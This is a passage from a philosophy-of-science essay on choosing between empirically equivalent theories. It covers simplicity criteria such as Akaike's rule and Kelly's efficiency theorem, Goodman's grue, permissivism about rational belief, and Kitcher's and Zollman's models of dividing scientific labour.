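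In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, Norton objects to calling these standards "values" or "virtues". Two people can hold contradictory values without either being mistaken, so the words suggest that scientists may choose their standards freely. His warning about vocabulary is fair, but it doesn't settle which kind of simplicity Kepler and a working astronomer should count.

*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a more radical problem, which the philosopher Samir Okasha raised by applying the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to scientific theories. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. Then A beats B on two of the three virtues, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so majority rule produces no winner. Arrow proved that any rule for combining rankings like these violates at least one condition that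 seems reasonable. However, his theorem assumes that we know only how the theories rank on each virtue. If scientists could also measure how much accuracy a given amount of simplicity is worth, they could avoid this result.

### Reasons to use a theory

Van Fraassen argues in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, part of *The Scientific Image*, that most of the virtues are reasons to use a theory or work on it but have no bearing on whether it is true. The exceptions are consistency, fit with observable facts, and how much the theory tells us about those facts. A theory that answers the questions we care about most will serve us better, but our interest does not make the theory more likely to be true. He thinks it "surely absurd" to suppose, without theological or metaphysical reasons, that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

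Van Fraassen treats explanation in the same way. Newton was free to leave the cause of gravity unexplained, but not to be inconsistent. Van Fraassen also points to the correlations that quantum theory predicts between distant particles, and says nobody insisted on an explanation that left the theory's predictions unchanged. This second example is weak, because Bohm's theory comes close to being such an explanation and has had supporters since the 1950s.

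Realists, who think we can have good reason to believe what science tells us about unobservable things, usually reply by appealing to inference to the best explanation. This rule lets us infer that a hypothesis is probably true if it would explain the evidence better than any available rival. Someone who comes home to a broken window and a missing television infers that there has been a burglar, and realists think physicists infer that electrons exist in the same way. But burglars are observable, so anyone who believes that all observable things are as they would be if there had been a burglar already believes in the burglar. Van Fraassen can therefore accept the everyday inference without extending it to electrons. He has also objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot, which is close to Kyle Stanford's worry about unconceived rivals.

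A better argument for the realist starts from van Fraassen's own belief that successful theories will go on making correct predictions. This belief also goes beyond the evidence, since infinitely many curves fit any set of readings. He accepts that believing a theory's predictions is a risk, and defends it as the smallest risk that lets us take full advantage of the theory. That defence explains why we should trust some curve, but not why we should trust the straight line instead of one of the cubics. Simplicity is the obvious candidate for explaining that choice.

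### Simpler curves and better predictions

In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober offered a reason to favour simple curves that assumes nothing about whether the world is simple. Norton, in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, calls it quite a revelation for philosophers, who had mostly treated simplicity as an obscure metaphysical notion. Forster and Sober relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It concerns families of curves, such as all straight lines or all cubics, and estimates how accurately the best-fitting member of a family will predict new data:

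estimated accuracy = (1/N) × [log L − k].

N is the number of data points, L is the likelihood of the family's best-fitting curve, and k is the number of adjustable numbers in the family.

The theorem subtracts k because measurements contain errors. A flexible curve fits the errors in the old data, but the new data will have different ones. On average, fitting these errors raises log L by ½ for each adjustable number on the old data and lowers it by ½ on the new data, so log L is higher on the old data by 1 for each adjustable number.

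Suppose that someone takes readings at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gets −0.5, 2, 2, 2 and 4.5. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In that case log L is a constant minus half the sum of the squared misses. The best straight line is y = x, which misses the readings by 0.5, 1, 0, 1 and 0.5. The squares add up to 2.5, and a line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. These readings also happen to lie exactly on a cubic, which has four adjustable numbers. If we ignore the constant and the division by N, which do not affect the order, the scores are:

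line: −1.25 − 2 = −3.25

cubic: 0 − 4 = −4.

The line has the better score although the cubic fits perfectly. But if the experimenter repeated all five measurements and got the same readings, the line's squared misses would add up to 5, and the cubic would have the better score, −4 against −4.5. With more data, the same wiggle is less likely to be error. Scoring theories this way sets how much accuracy is needed to make up for a loss of simplicity, which a mere ranking does not.

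The theorem covers new readings taken in the same way and at the same values of x. At x = 5, the line predicts 5 and the cubic predicts 12, and we can't use the theorem to decide which to believe.

The scores also don't measure how likely a theory is to be true. Every straight line is also a member of the cubic family, with zeros in front of x² and x³, so the true curve is at least as likely to be in the cubic family as in the family of lines. Yet the lines can have the better score. Akaike's rule may even favour a family that we know to be false, because when the true curve bends only slightly, a line will often predict better than a cubic that fits the errors in the data. Forster and Sober's argument therefore shows that simplicity can help with prediction, which van Fraassen could accept. It also cannot help us choose between Bohm's theory and Everett's, because the two give the data the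 same likelihood and neither has an extra number to adjust.

### The fewest changes of mind

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, connects simplicity with truth in a different way. He compares methods that are all certain to reach the truth eventually, using measures that include how often a scientist chooses a false answer, how often the scientist reverses an opinion, and when the reversals happen. He proves that the methods that perform best in the worst case on these measures are those that always choose the simplest theory compatible with experience and keep it for as long as it remains the simplest.

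Imagine two physicists, Ann and Bob, who want to know how many kinds of particle exist. The number is finite, and every kind will eventually appear, but nobody knows when. Two have appeared so far. Ann always gives the number already seen, so she answers two. Bob suspects there is another and answers three.

If no third kind appears, Bob has to switch his answer to two at some point, or he would never reach the truth in a world with only two kinds. If the third kind then appears, he has to go back to three, so he has changed his mind twice and Ann only once. If there are only two kinds, Bob changes his mind once and Ann never does. Bob does better only if the third kind appears before he switches to two, and he can't ensure that. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson extend the result to scientists who choose their answers partly at random, which matters because random strategies often do better in the worst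 case than fixed ones.

The theorem does not imply that there are probably only two kinds of particle, and Bob may already be right. Ann will reach the truth, but there is no limit on how long that may take, and she will never know that she has made her last change. The argument also assumes that the evidence will eventually settle the matter, so it does not help physicists choose between two theories that make all the same predictions.

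In the discussion under *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a LessWrong post, one reader objected that a large number of particles would probably have some underlying reason, so looking for a pattern would be quicker than counting. Another correctly replied that this assumes the world has a short description, whereas Kelly's theorem does not. Still, physicists do look for patterns. They expected a sixth quark for years before they detected it in 1995, because the five known quarks left an obvious gap in a family. They were behaving like Bob about the number of quarks but like Ann about the number of families, so the simplest answer depends on the question. *Occam's Razor*, a page of notes, likewise finds the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, though it treats this as a solvable problem.

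### Grue and the choice of language

Even when comparing formulas, people can mean several things by "simple". McAllister, in *The Simplicity of Theories*, cites three rules for choosing a formula that fits the data: prefer whole-number powers, prefer the lowest power, or prefer the fewest variables. Between y = x² and y = x^1.5, the first rule favours x² and the second favours x^1.5.

Goodman's "grue" raises a deeper difficulty, which is that a theory's simplicity can depend on the language used to state it. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before it. "All emeralds are grue" looks like a complicated way of predicting that emeralds examined after that date will be blue. A further word, "bleen", applies to things that are blue and first examined before the date, or green and not examined before it. Someone who grew up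 with these two words would need the date to define "green": a green thing is grue if first examined before the date, and bleen otherwise. In that language, "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter law, because "all emeralds are green" has to be spelled out using the date.

The same reversal works for curves. Take the line y = x and the cubic y = x³ − 3x² + 3x, which pass through the same three points, and suppose that instead of y we record

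z = y − x(x − 1)(x − 2).

The cubic becomes z = x, a straight line, and the old line becomes z = −x³ + 3x² − x. Anyone who prefers the straight line will choose a different theory depending on whether they record y or z.

This affects Akaike's rule too. Take the five readings again and let q(x) be the fixed cubic that equals −0.5, 1, 0, −1 and 0.5 at the five values of x. The family

y = a + bx + q(x)

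has only two adjustable numbers, a and b, and it fits the readings perfectly when a = 0 and b = 1. Its score is 0 − 2 = −2, which beats both the line and the ordinary cubic. To someone who records y − q(x), these curves are simply the straight lines. Defenders of the rule can answer that whoever proposed this family chose q after seeing the readings, and the theorem applies only to families chosen independently of the data. The answer is sound, but it means that we need some reason to put the ordinary lines on the list beforehand. Solomonoff's priors, which depend on the programming language, have the same weakness.

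Goodman thought we should prefer the words that people have used successfully in past predictions, which favours "green" over "grue". Others reply that we can see whether an emerald is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. Both replies appeal to something beyond the form of the two laws, either a record of success or a fact about human eyes, and that seems right. Galileo relied on similar background knowledge when he assumed that the law of fall did not depend on the unit of time, and scientists usually have some reason for measuring one quantity and not another. Their preference for the simpler law is therefore only as well justified as that background knowledge. The seed and ring versions of the Persephone story are about equally simple in any ordinary language, and we have no background knowledge about magic fruit that would help us choose between them.

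### Support that comes through a wider theory

Background knowledge can also favor one theory over another more directly. Laudan and Leplin argued in 1991 that empirical equivalence may not last. In the same paper, they added that two theories with exactly the same observable consequences may still have unequal support, because evidence can support one of them through a more general theory that implies it but not its rival.

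Seminar slides titled *Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin* (2020) outline their main example, continental drift. If the continents have moved a long way, the climate of each region must have changed, and its old rocks should be magnetized in a different direction from its new ones. Cooling rock records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which is level at the equator and steeper towards the poles, so the angle shows how far north or south the rock formed. According to *Paleomagnetic Evidence for Plate Tectonics*, the angle is steeper in progressively younger European rocks because Europe was moving north, and work of this kind in the 1950s was the first new evidence for drift.

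The claim that climates have changed does not imply anything about magnetism. But magnetism supports drift, and drift implies that climates have changed. Suppose a geologist gives drift a probability of 0.2, and thinks that without drift there is a 0.3 chance that every region's climate has changed. The probability of the climate claim is then

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

If the magnetic evidence raises the probability of drift to 0.9, and bears on climate only through drift, the probability of the climate claim becomes

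0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93.

One can construct a rival to the climate claim on which climates never changed, but everything observable is just as it would be if they had. The two are incompatible, so the rival's probability can be at most 0.56 before the magnetic evidence and 0.07 after it.

Laudan and Leplin add that a correct prediction may not support a theory. The hypothesis that reading scripture brings on puberty implies that boys who read scripture for years will reach puberty. In an invented study of boys in Lynchburg, Virginia, all the boys do, but they would have reached puberty anyway.

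Evidence for one part of a wider theory does not always support the other parts. We could form a general theory by joining "old rocks point in a different direction" to "the Moon is made of cheese". The magnetic evidence would support the first half, and the whole theory implies the second, but we would have learned nothing about the Moon. Continental drift does connect the magnetic and climatic changes, because the movement of a continent would cause both, so evidence of one is a reason to expect the other.

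According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Earman replies that nobody can tell how serious underdetermination is without specifying a method for learning from evidence, which Laudan and Leplin do not do. Under Bayes' rule, their example looks less like an exception. Given what the geologist believes about drift, the climate claim makes the magnetic readings more probable than its rival does. The two claims therefore have the same observable consequences but different likelihoods, so a Bayesian would not consider them tied.

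A critic can also propose a broader rival. Suppose that the continents never moved, but that rocks, fossils and everything else observable are just as they would be if they had. This rival imitates the general theory, including its predictions about magnetism, so the magnetic evidence cannot favour drift over it. Laudan and Leplin could look for a still more general theory that implies drift, such as an account of heat and motion inside the Earth, but the critic can imitate that as well. *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination* makes the related complaint that, in a later version of the argument, Leplin wants to use only auxiliary assumptions that fit well with theories already confirmed. The imitation of drift is a poor explanation, like Norton's world that began in 4004 BC. That is a good reason to ignore it, but the reason does not come from the geological evidence.

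## Is it irrational to believe one of two equally supported theories?

Suppose one physicist believes Bohm's theory and another believes Everett's, although both have read the same papers and accept the same experimental results. Each thinks the arguments, taken together, favour the theory they believe. A third physicist weighs everything, finds the two theories equally well supported, and believes Everett's anyway. All three might be described as believing a theory that the evidence supports no better than its rival, but only the third believes a theory while judging a rival to be just as well supported. The other two raise the separate question of whether people who share their evidence can disagree without either of them being unreasonable.

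### Can people with the same evidence rationally disagree?

The philosophers Richard Feldman and Roger White defend uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence allows at most one rational attitude (belief, disbelief or suspended judgement) to any claim. Permissivism is the denial of uniqueness. Paul Forrester concedes in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* (2024) that one exception would refute uniqueness, since it is a claim about every case.

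Gideon Rosen thought it obvious that reasonable people can disagree even after studying the same evidence carefully, as jurors do, or palaeontologists arguing about what killed the dinosaurs. One reply is that people bring different experiences to a question, so they never have quite the same evidence. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, answers that if such differences counted as evidence about dinosaurs, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more of it than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, reports a better objection from Nathan Ballantyne. When we read about careful jurors who disagree, we may be judging that they are reasonable people, and reasonable people sometimes form unreasonable beliefs.

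Permissivists also argue that uniqueness is implausibly exact. Someone who keeps seeing only black ravens may eventually believe that all ravens are black. Uniqueness implies that there is a precise number of ravens, say 28, at which this person must stop suspending judgement and start believing. It is hard to see what could determine that number. But the argument shows at most that belief and suspension are both reasonable near the boundary. It doesn't support the idea that, after seeing the same ravens, one person could reasonably believe that all ravens are black and another that some are not.

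### White's pills and two replies

White's 2005 paper "Epistemic Permissiveness" argues against that stronger idea by comparing two people. The first has no evidence about a claim and randomly takes one of two pills. One pill makes her believe the claim and the other makes her believe its negation. If she remembers how she got her belief, she can't reasonably keep it, because the opposite is just as likely to be true. The second person studies a body of evidence, knowing that it permits both beliefs, and reasons her way to one of them. White argues that she is no better off than the first, because the fact that her belief is rational gives her no reason to think it true when the opposite belief would have been equally rational.

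Thomas Kelly replied by appealing to people's goals. The American philosopher William James had pointed out that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims conflict, since believing more claims lets us catch more truths but also risks more errors. Kelly suggested that there are several reasonable ways to balance the two.

We can see how far this goes by putting numbers on it. Let a true belief be worth 1 point, let a false one cost c points, and let suspending judgement score 0. If a claim has probability p, the expected score for believing it is

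p − c(1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). For someone with c = 1, that means any claim more likely than not. For someone with c = 4, the claim must be more than 80% likely. If the evidence makes a claim 70% likely, the first person should believe it and the second should suspend judgement. But whatever c is, neither would do better by believing the opposite, which is only 30% likely. So differing goals cannot explain why one physicist believes Bohm's theory and another Everett's, unless the two already disagree about how probable the theories are. Jackson (2026), in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, makes the same criticism of recent work on attitudes to risk, including a 2025 paper in which Quanbeck and Worsnip argue that one person may sometimes choose between being bold and believing, or being cautious and suspending judgement.

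Thomas Kelly thought the argument might also work for degrees of confidence. Two people with the same evidence about an election might reasonably be 70% and 60% confident that the Democrat will win, because one cares more about believing truths and the other about avoiding errors. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, argues that this fails. A common way to score a credence (a degree of confidence) is to penalise it by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Someone who is 70% confident expects a credence of x to incur a penalty of

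0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x²,

which is smallest when x = 0.7. Other rules punish bad mistakes more or less heavily, but all those that Horowitz regards as acceptable agree that a person who is 70% confident should stay at 70%. A rule that penalises the distance itself does not. It gives 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x, which is smallest when x = 1, so it advises anyone who is 70% confident to become certain. Goals therefore make no difference in ordinary cases, or else they give terrible advice. If two Bayesians share their evidence and end up at 70% and 60%, they must have begun with different priors.

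Schoenfield's reply to White is more promising, because it applies to differences of that kind. Schoenfield argues that what people should believe depends partly on their epistemic standards, the general way they form beliefs from evidence. More than one set of standards can be reasonable, but each person expects their own to lead to the truth more reliably than the others. Schoenfield imagines Sally, an atheist persuaded by the existence of evil and the simplicity of a world without God. Sally accepts that a theist could weigh the same arguments differently and still be rational, but she would still refuse White's pill. If it changed only her belief, she might end up with one that her standards count against. If it changed her standards too, she would be relying on standards that she now considers less reliable.

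White gives an example that challenges this. A student is undecided about whether philosophers can separate statements that are true because of what words mean from statements that are true because of how the world is. The student knows that Oxford graduates come to believe in this distinction, that Harvard graduates come to reject it, and that both groups do so rationally and on the same evidence. Then a letter arrives offering the student a place at Oxford. Normally, if you know that you will rationally believe something once you are better informed, you should believe it already. (Van Fraassen defended a principle of this sort in 1984.) That would mean the student should now accept the distinction, but nobody should accept it because of an admissions letter.

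Schoenfield answers that we should defer to our future selves only if they will reason by our present standards, and that Oxford would change the student's standards. This is consistent but odd, because it means you should refuse the pill, yet may keep the belief if you discover that you took one years ago and it gave you reasonable standards. It is also odd, as Smith points out, that Sally has to think theists respond rationally to the same evidence she has and are still less likely to be right. She must then have some way of reaching the truth besides responding rationally to evidence, and she can only check her standards by using them. Schoenfield replies, fairly, that people who believe in uniqueness can't justify their standards independently either.

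White later added that if evidence permits both beliefs, a person could switch between them at will, "relieved to find" each time that the new opinion was true. In *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, Elizabeth Jackson and Greta LaFore answer that the evidence alone may leave a question open even if the evidence and a person's standards together settle it. Sally can't switch, because her standards and the evidence together settle what she should believe.

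Jackson and LaFore also think that epistemologists have overlooked obvious examples of permissivism in science. Palaeontologists disagree about whether the plates and spikes of *Stegosaurus* controlled its temperature, protected it or helped members of the species to recognise one another. Philosophers of science accept that current evidence sometimes fails to settle such questions, but this does not establish permissivism. When the evidence doesn't settle which of the three theories to believe, the only reasonable response may be for everyone to suspend judgement, as a defender of uniqueness would recommend. To establish permissivism, one also has to show that a palaeontologist who believes one of the theories is being reasonable.

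### When informed experts divide

Philosophers call people "epistemic peers" if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen thinks you should become less confident when you find a peer disagrees with you. Thomas Kelly has argued that the disagreement by itself is no reason to change your mind.

Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec invented a case to support permissivism, but it also helps here. Ten people in a room share all their evidence but reason about it in different ways. Whenever they consider a hypothesis, nine of them reach the right answer and one the wrong answer, and nobody can predict who. Each person is therefore right 90% of the time, and it seems rational for each to believe their own conclusion, even though one of them will believe the opposite of the other nine.

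Smith considers two people with equally reliable methods who compare their conclusions and disagree. In the room, one of them must be the dissenter, and it is equally likely to be either. Each person's chance of being right drops from 90% to 50%, so both should suspend judgement. If a third person joins them, whoever agrees with the newcomer is certainly right, because there is only ever one dissenter.

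This counts against part of Schoenfield's view. Schoenfield argues that disagreement should worry you only if it suggests that your belief is irrational, and that it doesn't suggest this when the evidence permits both beliefs. Nobody in the room has reason to suspect irrationality, yet two people who disagree should still lose confidence. Their case differs from Sally's because they know their methods have been equally successful, whereas she thinks hers is better. She can think so because there is no agreed record of who has been right about God, but this also means she has no record of success to support her confidence in her standards. Physicists who disagree about Bohm and Everett are in a similar position. They can compare their records on questions that experiments have answered, but no experiment will show which of them tends to be right when two theories make the same predictions.

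*Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* argues that permissivism is much less plausible for disputes with three or more competing views. If experts split evenly between five incompatible theories, at least four-fifths of them are wrong, and an expert who claims no better judgement than the others should expect to be among them. But we may learn little from counting experts if most of them absorbed the view of the department that trained them, as White's student expects to do.

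### Believing one theory while judging them equal

Schoenfield's defence does not help the third physicist, whose standards do not favour either theory. If two incompatible theories are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 1/2, and if there are a thousand equally likely variants, none can have a probability above 1/1,000. Someone who believes one of them therefore believes something that, by their own estimate, is no more likely to be true than false, and with a thousand variants is almost certainly false. Valuing truth highly does not justify the belief either. In the scoring system above, believing a claim with a probability of 1/2 is worthwhile only if c is less than 1, and a person who minds error that little should also believe, before the toss, that a fair coin will land heads.

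The obvious alternative is to suspend judgement, which doesn't require a credence of 1/2. Someone who suspends judgement about ten equal variants will have a credence of at most 1/10 in each, and someone with very mixed evidence may have no exact credence, only a range such as 0.4 to 0.6. Credences are useful in practice because people can act on them without believing a theory. A physicist who is 50% confident in Everett's theory can use that credence to decide whether to bet on it or spend a year working on it.

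Jackson (2026), a draft chapter of a book on permissivism, argues that we are not always required to suspend judgement. It distinguishes ties from mixed evidence. In a tie, the considerations on each side match, as with a fair coin or two equally reliable experts who contradict each other, and Jackson agrees that we should then suspend judgement. Mixed evidence is harder to weigh. An American football team considering a young quarterback may have excellent statistics about him, film suggesting that his teammates made him look good, and scouts who disagree about his character. One way to tell the two cases apart is to add a little more evidence. The slightest bias in the coin would break the tie, but one more favourable scout would not settle whether the quarterback will succeed. Jackson thinks the team may rationally believe that he will succeed, believe that he will fail, or suspend judgement.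 The chapter also uses the example of choosing between quantum theories with collapse and theories with branching worlds.

One of Jackson's arguments for this starts from inference to the best explanation. If it can be rational to believe the best explanation, then when two explanations are equally good, and good enough, it can be rational to believe either. Otherwise, Jackson says, we would have to suspend judgement about a great many things. The inference looks doubtful, because part of what entitles us to believe the best explanation is that nothing else is as good. In Jackson's own example of ordinary inference, a doctor sees a cough, a fever, fatigue and a shadow on an X-ray, and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. If tuberculosis explained all of this equally well, the doctor shouldn't believe that it was pneumonia, however good an explanation that was, and should order another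 test. Suspending judgement is also less disruptive than Jackson implies, since the doctor can start treatment, and the team can hire the quarterback, without believing that things will turn out well.

James is the most famous defender of believing when the evidence cannot decide. In his lecture "The Will to Believe" (1896), he argued that we may let our feelings settle a question that the evidence can't, provided that both answers are live possibilities for us, we cannot avoid choosing, and a great deal depends on the choice. He was thinking mainly of religion. Holley (2014), in *Practical Considerations and Evidence In James's Permission To Believe*, reads him more cautiously, as holding that evidence too weak for a purely theoretical question may be good enough when we urgently need to act. On either reading, James offers little to the third physicist. He said that scientific questions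 hardly ever force us to choose, and that it makes no difference to most people whether they have a theory of X-rays. He also discussed beliefs that help to make themselves true, such as a belief that someone will like you, but believing Everett's theory does not help to make it true.

Van Fraassen allows more freedom than any of these writers. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), he compares rationality to a legal system that permits whatever it does not expressly forbid, and calls it "bridled irrationality". It forbids only incoherence, such as contradicting oneself or having credences that break the rules of probability. On this view, usually called voluntarism, a physicist can rationally be 90% confident in Everett's theory even though no experiment favours it. But a physicist who says that Bohm's theory is just as likely, and also that Everett's is true, is incoherent. So if "equally supported"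 means equally likely, even van Fraassen's standard rules out what the third physicist does. If it means only that the experiments favour neither theory, he would permit the belief.

Whether the belief is irrational therefore depends on what it means to have "no reason to prefer" one variant. If it means that the evidence does not favour the variant, believing it may still be rational. To decide, we would have to examine what else the believer relies on, such as a prior or a view about what makes a good explanation. If it means having no argument that would persuade someone with different standards, then nearly every belief would count as irrational, including the belief that the Earth's axis is tilted.

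Believing one variant is irrational if the believer knows of the others and accepts no evidence, background knowledge or standard of explanation that favours it over them. Almost anyone who has thought about both the seed and ring versions of the Persephone story would be irrational to believe one over the other. A Greek child who had heard only the seed version, from trusted elders, had a reason to believe it, but a traveller who heard each version in a different town, from equally trustworthy people, had no reason to believe either.

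## Can it be rational to advocate a theory one does not think more likely than its rivals?

A physicist who thinks Bohm's theory and Everett's equally likely should not believe either, but may still have to choose one to work on. People can rely on a theory or work on it without believing it. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's laws accepts them as a working basis, knowing they are not strictly true. A researcher who develops and tests a theory is pursuing it, and one who publicly defends it over its rivals is advocating it. Larry Laudan argued in 1977 that whether to accept a theory and whether to pursue it are separate questions. Philosophers of science now use his phrase "context of pursuit" for the stage at which researchers work on promising but unconfirmed theories.

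Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes a scientist who advocates a theory she thinks less likely than its rival. Ellie, an entomologist, studies the bright wing colours of the Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and she agrees that this is the most likely explanation. But she decides to work on a newer theory, that the moths use the colours to signal to one another, because few people are studying it. In her papers she defends this theory against objections and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she does not believe it.

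Ellie's research and her public statements need separate justifications. She may have good reason to study the signalling theory because few other people are studying it, but that isn't evidence about whether the theory is true of moths.

### Why scientists should divide the work

In 1774, almost every chemist in Europe thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Thirty years later, Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence supported phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, they would all have switched theories as soon as they heard the result. Kitcher thinks anyone directing their research would have wanted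 some chemists on each theory, both before noon and after.

A small example shows why. Suppose that ten scientists face two theories, exactly one of which is true, and that each has an even chance of being the true one. If n people work on the true theory, they establish it with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, as if each had an independent one-in-five chance of finding the crucial evidence. People working on the false theory never succeed. If all ten work on the same theory, the probability that the community finds the truth is

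0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.45.

If five work on each, it is

0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 0.67.

Now suppose that one theory is the favourite, at odds of 60 to 40. Kitcher has a formula for how many of N people should work on the favourite:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two theories and k measures how quickly extra people improve the chance of success. Here k is −ln 0.8, or 0.223, and n comes to 5.9. Six on the favourite and four on its rival give the community a 0.68 chance of success, compared with 0.54 if all ten work on the favourite. The tenth person to join the favourite would add only 0.016 to the community's chance, whereas the first person to work on the rival adds 0.08. It is best for all ten to work on the favourite only if the odds in its favour exceed about 7.5 to 1.

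A scientist can believe the favourite and pursue its rival, but Kitcher argues that this still needs explaining, because a scientist who wants only to hold true beliefs would apparently do best to pursue the likelier theory. Working on the rival makes sense for someone who cares about what the whole community learns, and it can also make sense for someone who wants a prize. If everyone working on the successful theory has an equal chance of winning the prize, people have a reason to avoid a crowd. In the 60 to 40 example, selfish scientists would stop switching once seven were working on the favourite and three on its rival, and the community's chance of success would be 0.67, almost the best possible. When two theories are equally likely, a scientist need not be altruistic or ambitious to work on either, because neither is likelier to lead to false beliefs.

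These figures depend on the assumption that the first few people contribute most. Kitcher also considers research that makes little progress until enough people have joined. In that case, a lone scientist who leaves the likelier theory may achieve almost nothing, and a whole laboratory may have to move together. If a field has too few people to give even one theory a full trial, it is best to put them all on the likelier one.

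Kitcher extends the argument to cases in which scientists can settle a dispute only by giving both theories a fair trial. If there are enough people to do that, dividing the work is better when

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the two theories, and p is the chance that a true theory will overcome its present problems if enough people work on it. u₁ is the value of having everyone work on the true theory from the start, and u₂ is the smaller value of settling the dispute after dividing the work. When the theories are equally probable, the right-hand side is zero, so dividing the work is better if it has any chance of settling the dispute.

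That condition excludes some of the hardest ties. If Bohm's and Everett's theories make all the same predictions, no experiment will settle which is right, though people who work on them may find a flaw in one of the explanations, or a better theory. The condition also excludes the variants of the Persephone story, because nobody knows of any research that would show whether she ate a magic seed or wore a magic ring. Even if such research existed, dividing the work among a thousand equally likely variants would achieve very little. If ten scientists each studied a different variant, each with the same one-in-five chance of establishing it if it were true, the probability of finding the right story would be 10 × 0.001 × 0.2, or 0.2%.

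### Holding on to a theory for a time

Kitcher's calculation starts from fixed probabilities, but in practice scientists learn from one another's results and change their minds. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated communities that do this, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains how his models work. In a simple version, doctors choose between an old drug, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which they know is either very slightly better or very slightly worse. The new drug actually works 50.1% of the time. In each round, every doctor gives the drug they currently think is better to 1,000 patients, then uses Bayes' rule to learn from their own results and those of any colleagues they are in touch with.

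With success rates this close, the new drug will cure fewer than 500 patients in about 46% of batches of 1,000. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a few unlucky batches can persuade the whole group to go back to the old drug, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

In 2010, Zollman reported two ways to reduce this risk. One is to limit communication, for instance by arranging the doctors in a ring so that each sees only two colleagues' results. The other is to give the doctors stronger initial opinions, so that they take longer to give up a drug. Either method keeps some doctors testing each drug for longer. Combining the two worked badly, because doctors with strong opinions who saw few results could go on disagreeing for all 10,000 rounds of a simulation.

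Rosenstock and her colleagues ran the simple version at least 10,000 times at each of many settings and found that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of conditions. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage is less than two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time. It disappears at 52.5%, when only about one batch in twenty is misleading. Larger groups also gain little from limiting communication. With a hundred doctors and the original 50.1% drug, a fully connected group settles on the better drug in 99.12% of runs and a ring in all of them. But the ring takes 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

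This result does not count against holding on to a theory. Rosenstock and colleagues say all the models they discuss support the need for temporary diversity of opinion. When a question is hard, they recommend relying on stubborn or exploratory researchers rather than restricting communication, because these researchers keep testing both theories and can still use everyone's data. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that whatever keeps opinions diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

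Zollman's historical example has not held up as well as his models. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. His method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that cause most ulcers, which Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified in the 1980s. Zollman suggested that doctors gave up the bacterial theory too soon because so many of them trusted Palmer's study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the theory before he published. The case is therefore poor evidence that scientists can share results too freely, though it may still be an example of a theory that needed a few more stubborn supporters.

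The simulated doctors prescribe a drug and report the results honestly, but they never argue for it. The models therefore give a reason to keep testing an unpopular theory, but not to tell others that it is better. Rosenstock and her colleagues also mention a related model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which biased researchers try to win others over to their view. There, communities do better when their members are well connected.

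### Endorsing a theory one doubts

Kitcher does not always separate working on a theory from defending it. One of his examples is Alexander du Toit, who kept developing and advocating continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks geology benefited from du Toit's choice, even if it was irrational by ordinary standards.

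Fleisher argues that people in du Toit's position can be rational. He calls their attitude endorsement. Researchers who endorse a theory are inclined to assert it, feel obliged to defend it, reason from it, plan their research around it, and stay committed to it when contrary evidence appears. They do this only within their own field, to help inquiry go well. They must also regard the theory as a live option, which means not knowing it to be false. For that reason, Fleisher says, nobody can properly endorse the claim that humans are not changing the climate. But a researcher may endorse a theory that is less likely to be true than false, even though it would be irrational to believe it.

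Fleisher argues that endorsement can be rational because more kinds of reason can support it than can support belief. Reasons to believe a theory must bear on whether it is true, while reasons to endorse it can also include anything that promotes the discovery of truth in a way the field's standards recognise, such as the need to spread people across theories. Working near a good sandwich shop might improve someone's research, but no field counts that as a reason to endorse a theory. Fleisher borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's idea of rewarding scientists according to how much they add to a project's chance of success. In the example of the ten scientists, the first person to take up the neglected theory adds far more than the tenth to join the favourite, so Fleisher would say that each scientist has a reason to prefer the neglected theory.

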